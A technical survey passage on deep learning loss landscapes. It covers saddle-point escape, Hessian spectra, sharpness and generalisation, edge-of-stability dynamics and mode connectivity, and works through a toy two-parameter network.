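Most results about deep non-linear networks concern only the first saddle, at the origin. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) study fully connected ReLU networks that start with very small random weights. A ReLU has a kink at zero, so they cannot use the Hessian at the origin and instead separate the overall size of the weights from their direction in parameter space. Near the origin, the direction changes much faster than the size. It settles on what they call an escape direction, and the weights then grow along it until the outputs are no longer small.

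In the fastest escape direction, the deeper layers are close to rank one. Bantzis and colleagues prove that the share of the squared singular values of layer ℓ that lies outside the largest one is at most

8c / (√ℓ − c)

where c depends on the data and the escape speed, and ℓ must exceed c². This is a weak guarantee at ordinary depths. If c = 1, for example, the bound is 100% at layer 81, and the theorem gives no information about earlier layers. They also construct a dataset for which the first layer has rank two in the fastest direction, so the whole network need not start out with rank one. That later saddles involve higher ranks is a conjecture.

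The length of the first plateau is the subject of Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*. They consider networks with a single output, squared loss and a smooth activation function such as tanh. The first r layers start with weights of scale ε, and the rest start at ordinary scale. The time to escape then depends on r:

| Small layers r | Escape time grows like |
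|---|---|
| 1 | a constant |
| 2 | ln(1/ε) |
| 3 or more | 1/ε^(r − 2) |

Making ε ten times smaller therefore makes the wait about ten times longer with three small layers and a hundred times longer with four. Total depth affects only the constants. The wait is also inversely proportional to the linear correlation between inputs and target, and the theory does not apply if this correlation is zero.

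Rawal and DeWeese also found that the first escape from a saddle can involve more than one feature. When the target combined several non-linear features, the network began to learn all of them together, because its single output gave it only one direction to grow in. The number of drops in a loss curve therefore doesn't reliably show how many features a network has learned.

In attention models, too, some weights can leave the origin while others stay near it. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a model whose weights start at scale ε. Two of its weight matrices line up with a single direction within a time proportional to ln(1/ε). The query and key weights, which determine where the model attends, stay at scale ε throughout this stage because the slopes that would make them grow vanish at the origin.

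*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) extends the analysis to later saddles, where some hidden neurons are active and the weights into and out of the others are zero. The results cover networks whose output scales with a fixed power of the weights, including ReLU networks. If training starts close enough to such a saddle, it stays nearby for a long time while the small weights line up in one direction. In experiments, the networks then approached another saddle of the same kind, but Kumar and Haupt could not prove that this must happen. They say that establishing saddle-to-saddle dynamics for a whole training run, especially in deeper networks, "remains an open problem".

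Complete results exist for some linear networks and for two-layer non-linear networks on particular data. In *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) study targets that depend on only a few of d inputs. They define the leap of a target as, roughly, the largest number of new inputs that the network has to combine at once. They conjecture that training time grows like d² for a leap of 1 or 2 and like d³ for a leap of 3. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of only 1, so it should be faster to learn than the shorter x₁x₂x₃, which has a leap of 3. They prove a version of the conjecture, in which training moves from saddle to saddle, for a class of functions on Gaussian data and under technical assumptions about how SGD runs.

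### Noise, larger weights and other optimisers

Most of this theory assumes exact gradients, but real training estimates them from random batches. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) add SGD noise to the equations for linear networks, assuming that the weights are balanced and already aligned with the components. The network still learns the components in order of size, but each takes longer. Experiments without those assumptions gave qualitatively the same results.

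They also show that the noise along a component peaks before the network has fully learned it. The two-parameter network is a simple example. Every example's gradient is zero both at the origin and at any solution, so the gradients can differ between examples only on the way from one to the other. If a = b, they differ most at ab = 1/3. Unlike a single loss value, gradient noise can therefore reveal which component a network is currently learning.

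The size of the initial weights matters more. If all three components in the earlier example start with a strength of 0.5, the smallest is already at half its final strength, and the other two reach half of theirs at t = 0.24 and 0.27. The plateaus and the order of learning both disappear. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear network can still have plateaus if its initial weights are large but low in rank, because it also starts near an invariant manifold. Its loss falls immediately and plateaus only later. Large random weights are almost never near such a manifold.

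But training can also proceed in stages when it starts from random weights of ordinary size. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, trained wide two-layer networks to imitate a teacher network of the same width. The networks first learned the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function, and individual neurons began to match individual teacher neurons only later. In 1995, Saad and Solla had traced a similar delay in narrow networks to an unstable state in which every student neuron resembles every teacher neuron equally. A plateau can therefore come from symmetry between neurons as well as from small weights.

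The optimiser can also remove the stages. Muon adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that the update's singular values are all about equal. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that a network trained with a simplified version of Muon no longer learns one direction at a time. In the three-component example, equal updates would make all the weights grow at the same speed from the start, so the network would finish learning the smallest component first. The order in which a network learns therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the loss landscape.

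Even where the theory applies, it predicts only that a model grows more complex, since each new saddle has more effective units than the last. It doesn't explain stages in which a model becomes simpler.

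## Curvature: sharp minima, flat minima and the step size

The curvature of the loss determines how quickly gradient descent leaves a saddle point and how large a step it can take at a solution without overshooting. Many researchers believe that the curvature at a solution also indicates how well the network will do on new data. The most common measure of curvature is the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

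Every solution of the two-parameter network satisfies ab = 1, and the Hessian there is

[[b², 1], [1, a²]]

The Hessian's determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is 0 and the other is the sum of the diagonal, a² + b². The sharpness is therefore 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although both settings compute y = x with zero loss. Increasing b by 0.01 raises the loss to 0.00005 at the first point and to 0.005 at the second.

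### A few steep directions and many flat ones

In a trained network, the Hessian's eigenvalues usually form a continuous bulk near zero, with a few isolated outliers far above it. Sagun and co-authors described this pattern in 2016 and 2017. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) credits them with observing that a classifier often has as many outliers as classes. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) reports the same pattern for larger networks and several datasets. One of the networks, VGG11, had 28 million parameters and only 50,000 training images, which would explain why so many of its eigenvalues were close to zero. Some eigenvalues were still negative after hundreds of passes through the data, so training had not reached a minimum in the strict sense.

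The Hessian is the sum of a response part, which measures how strongly the outputs react to the parameters, and an error part, which contains the curvature of the outputs weighted by the network's current errors. For the two-parameter network, the sum is

H(a, b) = [[b², ab], [ab, a²]] + (ab − 1) [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

The response part has eigenvalues 0 and a² + b². The error part is zero at every solution. At the origin the response part is zero, and the error part supplies the negative eigenvalue that makes the origin a saddle. In larger networks, *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* traces the outliers to the response part and most of the bulk to the error part. *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (2019) connects this to a general fact about matrices. If we add a random matrix to one that has only a few large eigenvalues, those eigenvalues barely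 move and the rest spread out into a bulk. If the random part is large enough, the bulk widens until it includes the outliers.

Outliers seem to develop as a network learns its task. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* notes that they are smaller, fewer or absent at the start of training, and also in networks deliberately trained to predict at random. Outliers can slow training. In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019), networks with large outliers trained slowly. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using the statistics of each batch, moved the outliers back into the bulk. A modified version brought them back and made training much slower. This is better evidence than a correlation that outliers slow training, though the modification may have had other effects.

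For large language models, even a single product of the Hessian with a vector is hard to compute, because the parameters are spread over many processors. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimate the product from two gradients:

Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)) / 2ε

At the solution (1, 1), with v = (1, 0) and ε = 0.1, the two gradients are (0.1, 0.11) and (−0.1, −0.09). Their difference divided by 0.2 is (1, 1), the first column of the Hessian. Granziol and Juarev applied the method to models with up to about 100 billion parameters and found that a common shortcut, which ignores the interaction between different blocks of parameters, can have an error as large as the quantity it approximates. The same shortcut turns the Hessian at (1, 1) into [[1, 0], [0, 1]], whose eigenvalues are 1 and 1 instead of 2 and 0, so it misses the flat direction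 along the valley floor.

These spectra are still coarse. Researchers compute them with the Lanczos algorithm, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian and gives one estimated eigenvalue per multiplication. *HessFormer* (2025) could run only ten multiplications on a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model before numerical errors produced spurious copies of eigenvalues. Researchers also disagree about how the eigenvalues fall off. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reports an exponential decay for a trained model, while Granziol and Juarev cite 2025 work by Tang and others that found a power law. Both descriptions imply many nearly flat directions, which fits later reports of large flat regions around language models.

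### The case for flat minima

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) traces the modern interest in flatness to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who tested an algorithm that searches for flat minima in 1997. They found that it could give the smallest difference between training and test performance on two-class problems. They argued that flat minima are simpler because one can round the weights coarsely without raising the loss much, so the solution takes less information to write down.

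Another argument is that the test loss has a slightly different surface from the training loss. If the surface shifts by 0.1 along one direction, the loss at the training minimum rises by half the curvature times 0.01, which is 0.01 for a curvature of 2 and 0.5 for a curvature of 100. But in practice, new data may change the surface in more complicated ways.

Keskar and co-authors renewed the idea in 2017. Networks trained with large batches often do worse on test data than those trained with small ones, and Keskar's group showed that this drop in performance went together with sharper minima. In 2020, Jiang and others found a strong correlation between sharpness and test performance across many small image classifiers. Critics replied that Jiang's method of comparison could hide cases where a measure fails.

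Foret and co-authors introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) in 2021 to make use of the connection. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This approximately minimises the worst loss within a distance ρ of the weights. For ρ = 0.1, the worst loss is about 0.01 around (1, 1) and 0.50 around (10, 0.1), so SAM favours the balanced solution. SAM improved accuracy on many image tasks, but this doesn't prove that flatness was the reason. Wen and others argued in 2023 that SAM does not necessarily find flatter minima.

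### Rescaling and measures that ignore it

Dinh and co-authors pointed out in 2017 that scaling one layer's weights up and the next layer's down can make a minimum of a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes. In the two-parameter network, this rescaling moves the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) and increases the sharpness fifty-fold. Sharpness in this sense therefore cannot by itself determine performance on new data. The two might still correlate, because training is more likely to produce some of the rescaled versions than others.

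Adaptive sharpness, proposed by Kwon and others in 2021, removes this dependence by changing each weight in proportion to its size. At a solution of the two-parameter network, a becomes a(1 + ε₁) and b becomes b(1 + ε₂). The new product is (1 + ε₁)(1 + ε₂), which does not depend on a or b, so every solution has the same adaptive sharpness.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether the claim holds with this correction. Enlarging the last layer's weights can reduce the cross-entropy of a classifier that already gets every training example right. The loss and the adaptive sharpness then shrink towards zero, although the predicted classes stay the same. They therefore measured sharpness with and without normalising the outputs.

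One of their tests used 56 vision transformers with the same architecture, trained from scratch on ImageNet photographs with different amounts of regularisation and data augmentation. They compared every pair of models and counted how often the sharper one also had the higher test error. The rank correlation was close to zero or negative. They also fine-tuned CLIP, which matches images with text, and the language model BERT. In several cases, sharper models made fewer errors on data unlike the training data. Overall, sharpness correlated with training choices such as the learning rate, and those choices helped performance in some settings and hurt it in others.

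*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) also found that flatter fine-tuned CLIP models did worse on such unfamiliar data. Measuring sharpness layer by layer was more informative than measuring it for the whole network, but the layer-by-layer comparison covered only four models.

Mason-Williams and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that used weight decay, data augmentation or SAM. They matched the random seeds and used two sharpness measures meant to withstand rescaling. One set of results covers 240 solutions found by two architectures on CIFAR-10, with two batch sizes and two learning rates. Regularised networks, including those trained with SAM, often ended in sharper minima and did better on test data. Among the unregularised networks, however, flatter solutions tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance. The relationship between flatness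 and generalisation can thus hold within one group of models but disappear or reverse across groups.

The scale of the outputs may explain part of this result. With cross-entropy loss, both measures shrink as a network assigns higher probability to the correct training labels. Regularisation usually limits how high those probabilities get, so the unregularised networks could look flatter merely because they had fitted the training data more closely.

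In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on 1%, 10% or all of the 60,000 MNIST training images, then compared them on the loss surface of the smallest dataset, where every network had a low loss. To measure the volume of the low-loss region around each network, they moved the weights in 500 random directions and recorded the distance r at which the loss reached 0.1. The volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, where n is the number of parameters. Networks trained on more data had much smaller low-loss regions and did far better on test images.

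The estimate is crude because the largest distances dominate it. With 1,000 parameters, a 1% increase in r multiplies the volume by about 21,000. Fan and colleagues argue that the ordering is still reliable, because random changes to the small-data networks could be larger before reaching the threshold. When they varied the batch size instead of the data, larger volumes went with better test accuracy, as Keskar's work would suggest. They also found that networks trained on extra images with wrong labels had small volumes. So good solutions and very bad ones can both be sharp on the loss surface of a small dataset, while training on that dataset finds the flat solutions in between.

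Some researchers think that the measures are at fault. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that the unevenness of the eigenvalues matters more than their size. They divide the eigenvalues of one layer's Hessian by their sum, which gives a list of numbers pᵢ that add up to one, and define sharpness as minus the Rényi entropy of that list:

−H_α = ln(Σ pᵢ^α) / (α − 1)

With α = 2, four equal eigenvalues of 1 give −1.39. The eigenvalues 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have the same sum but give −0.15, which counts as sharper. Multiplying all the eigenvalues by 100 changes neither result, so rescaling doesn't affect the measure as long as one computes it one layer at a time. Zhang, Sun and Liu report that the measure correlates strongly and consistently with test performance. They also report that a version of SAM based on it competes with the best existing versions. These results don't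 establish whether the measure holds up in the comparisons that adaptive sharpness failed. The learning coefficient, a measure of degeneracy, is also unaffected by rescaling.

The evidence supports a limited version of the original claim. Flatness can help rank models by test performance when they share a dataset and differ in one respect, such as batch size. It fails as a general indicator because data, regularisation and learning rate also change sharpness, and each has its own effect on test performance.

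### The limit that the step size sets

The effect of sharpness on training is much clearer. Near a minimum, as near a saddle, each step multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector by 1 − ηκ, where η is the learning rate and κ is the curvature. If κ exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weights overshoot the minimum and land further away each time. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss is therefore stable only if the sharpness is below 2/η. In the two-parameter network, η must be below 1 at (1, 1) and below 0.02 at (10, 0.1). With η = 0.03, a small error near (10, 0.1) changes sign and doubles at every step.

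In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that networks trained on the full dataset usually reach this limit and stay there, a state they called the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with squared error and a learning rate of 0.01. At that learning rate, the limit is 200. The sharpness rose to 200 over about 2,900 steps, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. The swings grew until the training loss went up. The sharpness then dropped below 200, the swings died down, and the cycle started again, though the loss kept falling over longer periods. By step 3,600, a second eigenvalue had also reached 200.

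The initial rise, called progressive sharpening, has no accepted explanation. The sudden drop does, and the two-parameter network is simple enough to show how it works. One step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by exactly

1 − η²(ab − 1)²

With tiny steps this factor is almost 1, which is why a² − b² stays constant in that limit. Larger steps shrink the difference as long as ab is not 1. A smaller difference means a flatter solution, because the sharpness at ab = 1 is √((a² − b²)² + 4).

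Suppose training starts at (2, 0.6) with η = 0.5, so the limit is 4. The last column of the table gives the sharpness of the solution that tiny steps would reach from each point.

| Step | a | b | Loss | Sharpness of that solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.020 | 4.15 |
| 1 | 1.94 | 0.40 | 0.025 | 4.12 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 0.62 | 0.025 | 4.08 |
| 5 | 1.89 | 0.40 | 0.031 | 3.96 |
| 10 | 1.89 | 0.61 | 0.013 | 3.78 |
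| 15 | 1.84 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 3.72 |
| End | 1.85 | 0.54 | 0 | 3.70 |

The nearest solution is too sharp for this learning rate, so b swings from side to side and the loss rises. These swings move the weights towards flatter solutions. After a few steps the sharpness is below the limit, and the swings shrink. Training with tiny steps would also have reached a loss of zero, but at a sharpness of 4.15.

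### From oscillations to the central flow

Damian and others showed in 2023 why this happens in general. Let w be the centre of the oscillation, u the sharpest direction, x the current displacement along it, and S the sharpness. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w)

The term xSu drives the oscillation and changes sign with x. The last term contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Since gradient descent subtracts the gradient, every step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness, by an amount that grows with the square of the displacement. The usual analysis of gradient descent leaves out this last term, so it predicts the oscillation but not the recovery.

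Tracking every swing is difficult, and with several unstable directions the motion is often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues therefore average over the swings. The displacement x averages to zero, and x² averages to the variance σ² of the oscillation. The centre then follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where the time t counts steps of gradient descent. To find σ², they work out how fast the sharpness changes along this path:

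dS/dt = η⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ − ½ησ²‖∇S‖²

The angle brackets denote a scalar product. The term that contains it is the rise in sharpness caused by moving downhill, and the other is the reduction caused by the oscillation. In experiments the sharpness stays near 2/η, so the two must cancel on average. Setting dS/dt to zero gives

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

These equations define the central flow when one eigenvalue is at the limit. Substituting σ² into the equation for the centre removes the part of the loss gradient that would raise the sharpness. The centre moves downhill within the region where S is at most 2/η, and follows the boundary if it reaches it. If the downhill direction already lowers the sharpness, σ² is zero and the path is the same as for tiny steps.

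When several eigenvalues of the Hessian are at the limit, a matrix Σ of variances and covariances replaces σ². Three conditions determine Σ uniquely: no Hessian eigenvalue may rise above 2/η, the oscillation may involve only directions whose curvature equals 2/η, and no variance may be negative. In the vision transformer, Σ predicted the size of the oscillations in each direction even where the individual swings looked erratic, and the centre stayed close to the actual path of the weights.

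The derivation is informal, so the theory relies on experimental tests. Cohen and colleagues found good agreement for several architectures. The predictions got worse at large learning rates and after large spikes in the loss, and they were generally less reliable with cross-entropy than with squared error. The theory also assumes exact gradients from the full dataset.

### What the loss curve contains

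The central flow separates the training loss into two parts. An oscillation of variance σ² in a direction of curvature 2/η raises the average loss by ½(2/η)σ² = σ²/η. Adding up all the oscillating directions gives

average training loss ≈ L(w) + (1/η) tr Σ

where tr Σ is the sum of the variances. If η is 0.01 and a single direction oscillates with a typical displacement of 0.01, the oscillation adds 0.01 to the loss.

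Cohen and colleagues prove that L(w), the loss at the centre, never increases along the central flow. When the loss curve rises at the edge of stability, L(w) may therefore still be falling while the oscillation grows, because the curve shows only the sum of L(w) and the loss added by the oscillation. One can estimate L(w) by averaging the weights over many steps, or by lowering the learning rate so that the oscillation dies down.

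Before sharpness reaches the limit 2/η, the loss falls smoothly and its curve shows no sign that sharpness is rising. The final loss value also doesn't show how the learning rate η affected the result. A higher learning rate speeds up movement along the path, but it also lowers the limit, which restricts the parameter settings the network can reach. This restriction can change the final model, including its performance on new data, even if the training loss ends up the same.

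### Newer models of the edge

The central flow takes it as given that the sharpness stays near 2/η. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, derives this behaviour from three equations instead. The centre moves along the average of the gradients at the two ends of the swing, the direction u turns towards the sharpest direction, and the displacement changes according to

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

In this model, one step of gradient descent takes a time η. If the limit is 200 and the sharpness is 210, the displacement grows by a factor of e^(0.1) ≈ 1.105 per step, close to the 1.1 that a quadratic loss would give. A larger displacement pushes the centre towards flatter regions, and a smaller one lets the sharpness rise again. The model therefore reproduces the first overshoot and the fading cycles after it, which the central flow averages away. Simulating the model takes about three times as much compute as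 gradient descent, which is less than the central flow needs, because the model does not have to solve for Σ.

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, explain how such models fit together. They separate the rapid swing from side to side, the slower growth and decay of the swings, and the still slower drift of the centre. Their own rod flow treats two consecutive positions as the ends of a rod and averages over only the rapid swing. The central flow also averages over the growth and decay. They derive both from a function of two parameter settings that Litman introduced, the edge coupling:

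A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

The coupling's gradient is zero exactly where gradient descent either stays put or jumps back and forth between w and w′ forever. For the quadratic loss ½Sx², with the two points at δ and −δ, the coupling equals δ²(S − 2/η), which changes sign at the edge of stability. Regis and Chewi use the coupling to derive flows for momentum and Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts the step for each parameter. They also correct an error in the original rod flow, which Marion had criticised for failing to capture the onset of self-stabilisation.

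Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, question the limit itself. They trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with many optimisers, each at five learning rates, and divided the observed sharpness by the limit predicted for that optimiser. For ordinary gradient descent, the typical ratio rose from 0.90 at the lowest learning rate to 1.62 at the highest. Adam's ratio stayed close to 1, but the ratio for AdaGrad, an older adaptive method, reached 21. So 2/η is a rough guide even for ordinary gradient descent.

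They propose measuring curvature along the step that the optimiser actually takes. The slope predicts a certain fall in the loss, and the curvature along the step cancels some of it. The ratio of the cancelled part to the predicted fall typically stayed below or near 1 for all the optimisers. This is partly true by definition, because the ratio is below 1 whenever a step lowers the loss. The ratio still helps to explain the large offsets, because an optimiser can tolerate a very sharp direction if its steps rarely point that way.

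### Random batches and flat minima

Most networks learn from random batches, and the full-data sharpness then usually settles below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity reaches the limit, which they call batch sharpness. It is the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient g, averaged with larger gradients counting more:

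batch sharpness = E[gᵀH_B g] / E[‖g‖²]

where H_B is the Hessian of the loss on the batch. Above 2/η, a step no longer lowers the loss on its own batch on average, at least for a quadratic loss.

The two-parameter network shows why this leads to flatter solutions. Suppose the inputs x follow a standard normal distribution and each batch contains one example. Near a solution, the curvature for that example is x²(a² + b²), and its squared gradient is proportional to x⁴. The batch sharpness is therefore (a² + b²) times E[x⁶]/E[x⁴]. This ratio is 15/3 = 5, so the batch sharpness is five times the ordinary sharpness. With η = 0.1, the batch sharpness reaches the limit of 20 when the ordinary sharpness is only 4. Large batches average out the differences between examples, so they allow an ordinary sharpness close to 20.

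Andreyev and Beneventano observed the same pattern in networks trained on parts of CIFAR-10 and another image dataset. Batch sharpness settled near 2/η for a range of batch sizes and learning rates, and ordinary sharpness settled lower for smaller batches. Unlucky sequences of batches sometimes caused a brief surge in both batch sharpness and loss. Differences between batches make the weights oscillate even in flat regions, so oscillation alone did not show that training had reached the limit. To test whether curvature was the limiting factor, Andreyev and Beneventano suddenly raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size. If it was, the loss surged, and otherwise the oscillations only became somewhat larger.

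This explains why small batches lead to flatter minima, which is half of Keskar's observation, without assuming that flatness improves performance on new data. It also suggests why the correlations vary so much between studies. If batch size and learning rate largely determine sharpness, comparing sharpness with test error mostly measures whether those settings happened to suit the task.

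## Basins and the low-loss paths between solutions

Sharpness describes the loss around a single solution, so it doesn't show how separately trained solutions are related. Two networks that start from different random weights usually reach similar losses at very different parameter settings. One can picture each as the bottom of its own valley, or both as points in one large valley. To find out which is right, researchers move the parameters from one solution to the other and record the loss on the way. The barrier of a path is how far the loss rises above its value at the ends:

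barrier = maxₜ L(θ(t)) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

where t runs from 0 at solution A to 1 at solution B. Two solutions are mode connected if some path between them has no significant barrier, and linearly mode connected if the straight line between them has none.

In the two-parameter network, the straight line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) crosses the origin, where the loss is ½, so the barrier is ½. Every other path between them also reaches a loss of ½, because the weight a has to go from positive to negative, and when it is zero the output is zero. The two branches of the curve ab = 1 are therefore separate valleys. Two points on the same branch are always mode connected, since one can follow the curve, but they may not be linearly connected. For example, the midpoint between (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) is (1.25, 1.25), where the loss is 0.158.

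In this area of research, a basin usually means a set of solutions that straight lines join without a significant barrier. The threshold for "significant" is a convention. *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) measures barriers by error rate, with a threshold of about two percentage points. A basin's boundary can also be unclear. The barrier between (1, 1) and (1.1, 1/1.1) is below 0.00001, and a chain of such short steps leads to (10, 0.1), but the straight line from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) has a barrier of about 2. Other researchers use "basin" to mean a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches the same minimum, and some work on language models uses it for the region around one model in which its performance stays the same.

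### How spare units join separate solutions

Adding a second hidden unit to the small network makes its output (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x and its loss ½(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 1)². The two old solutions become a = b = (1, 0) and a = b = (−1, 0), with the second unit's weights at zero. The straight line between them still has a barrier of ½. But if a = b = (cos θ, sin θ), the output is (cos²θ + sin²θ)x = x, so the loss is zero for every θ. Increasing θ from 0° to 180° therefore leads from one solution to the other at zero loss. At 90°, the second unit produces the entire output, so the first unit's weights can pass through zero and change sign without affecting it.

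This works because the second unit is spare. A linear network that must copy two inputs with only two hidden units needs an invertible matrix of incoming weights. The determinant of that matrix can't change sign without passing through zero, where the network can no longer tell all its inputs apart, so the solutions again form two separate sets. Swapping the two hidden units reverses the sign of the determinant. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses this fact to prove that, in such networks with two or more hidden units, suitable reorderings of the units connect all the solutions, so some of the gaps between solutions come only from how the units are numbered.

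Nguyen proved a general result about width in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019). A sublevel set contains every parameter setting whose loss is below a chosen threshold. Nguyen showed that every sublevel set is connected in deep networks with enough parameters and a piecewise-linear activation that always increases. In such a network, any two models with a training loss below 0.1 can be joined by a path that stays below 0.1. Leaky ReLU qualifies because it shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero, while plain ReLU doesn't because it is flat below zero. The two-parameter network's sublevel sets split in two for any threshold up to ½, but adding a second unit connects them.

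The theorem requires very wide networks because its proof needs a hidden layer whose outputs for all the training examples are linearly independent, which takes at least as many units as examples. For CIFAR-10, that means at least 50,000 units in one layer. The theorem also concerns only the training loss and doesn't limit how long or crooked the path may be.

### Finding curved paths

In 2018, two groups independently found low-loss paths between practical image classifiers. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) kept two trained networks fixed and joined them by two straight segments that meet at a movable bend. At each step, they picked a random point on the path, computed the gradient of the loss there, and used it to shift the bend, which lowers the average loss along the path. They also tried a smooth curve controlled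 by one movable point.

The best bend for the two-unit network is at a = b = (0, 1.22). It reduces the average loss along the path from 0.27 to 0.04 and the highest loss from 0.5 to 0.125. A small barrier remains because a path with a single bend can't follow the circle exactly.

In the real networks, the straight lines crossed regions of high error. On CIFAR-10, the test error at the worst point was 66% for a wide ResNet, 80% for a 158-layer ResNet and 90% for VGG-16, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Paths with one bend had nearly constant training loss and test error. These paths weren't unique. Two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, which were 50 apart in parameter space, found paths whose bends were 29.6 apart.

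*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) uses a method that chemists use to find how molecules change shape. The method places a chain of points on the straight line between two solutions and lets each point slide downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so the points can't all slide to the ends. It then adds points wherever the loss between neighbouring points is too high. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the first four rounds reduced the highest loss on the path fivefold. Finding one path took about as much computation as training the network.

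Such a search gives only an upper bound on the lowest possible barrier, because a better path may exist. Joining paths end to end can give a tighter bound. If the loss never exceeds 0.1 on a path from A to B or 0.2 on a path from B to C, then it never exceeds 0.2 on the combined path from A to C. Draxler and colleagues used this to replace poor paths with chains of better ones. They connected ten solutions for each architecture, with essentially no rise in training loss and only a slight rise in test error.

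The networks along these paths do not all compute the same function. In Draxler and colleagues' ResNets and DenseNets, any two solutions shared at most 70% of their misclassified test images. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one end of a path with those of a network further along it. Once the second network was 40% of the way along, the average was as accurate as one made from the two ends. Huang and Deng attribute the connected valleys to symmetries such as rescaling and reordering, but symmetries leave predictions unchanged, so they can't fully explain paths along which predictions change. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, argues that the common theoretical explanations fail to account for mode connectivity.

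### Straight paths after shared training

Loss stays much lower along a straight line between two networks if they share the beginning of their training. Frankle and colleagues introduced the term linear mode connectivity for such low-loss straight paths in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained copies of a network on the same data in different random orders. For small fully connected networks, starting from the same weights was enough to make the copies linearly connected. For large image networks, the copies also had to share their first passes through the data, according to the summary in *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022).

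A saddle point can produce this effect. In the two-parameter network, small gradient steps never change the sign of a + b. Training that starts near the origin therefore ends on one branch if the sum is positive and on the other if it is negative, and two independent random starts end on different branches half the time. If the network is copied once its weights have reached (0.1, 0.1), all the copies end on the same branch. Training larger networks may involve many such splits early on, though this example doesn't show that it does.

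Altıntaş and colleagues tested which training choices preserve linear connectivity when two copies of a network start from the same weights. The table gives the barriers they found in linear networks on MNIST, in percentage points of test error.

| Layers | SGD, learning rate 0.01 | Adam, learning rate 0.001 | Adam, learning rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1.30 |
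| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 47.74 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 73.78 | 68.22 |

All these networks can compute only linear functions, and all classified more than 90% of the test images correctly, so neither the task nor the accuracy explains the difference. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the barrier with Adam at the higher learning rate was 2.86 points. It fell to 0.23 when the learning rate rose gradually over the first 5% of training. This also suggests that the early steps determine which basin a network reaches. Harder datasets and sharing weights across an image, as convolutional networks do, both raised the barriers.

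Yunis studied whole sets of copies instead of pairs. Once the copies had shared enough training, the centre of the set performed better than the copies did. He trained over 300 copies of LeNet, a small image classifier, and found that they did not lie close to any lower-dimensional plane, so the basin extends in many directions.

### Reordering the hidden units

Networks trained from different random starts can have their hidden units in different orders, so a straight line between two of them averages the weights of units that may do unrelated jobs. The two-unit network has solutions at a = b = (1, 0) and a = b = (0, 1), which differ only in which unit is active. Halfway between them, the output is x/2 and the loss is 0.125. If we swap the second network's units before averaging, the two solutions coincide and the barrier disappears.

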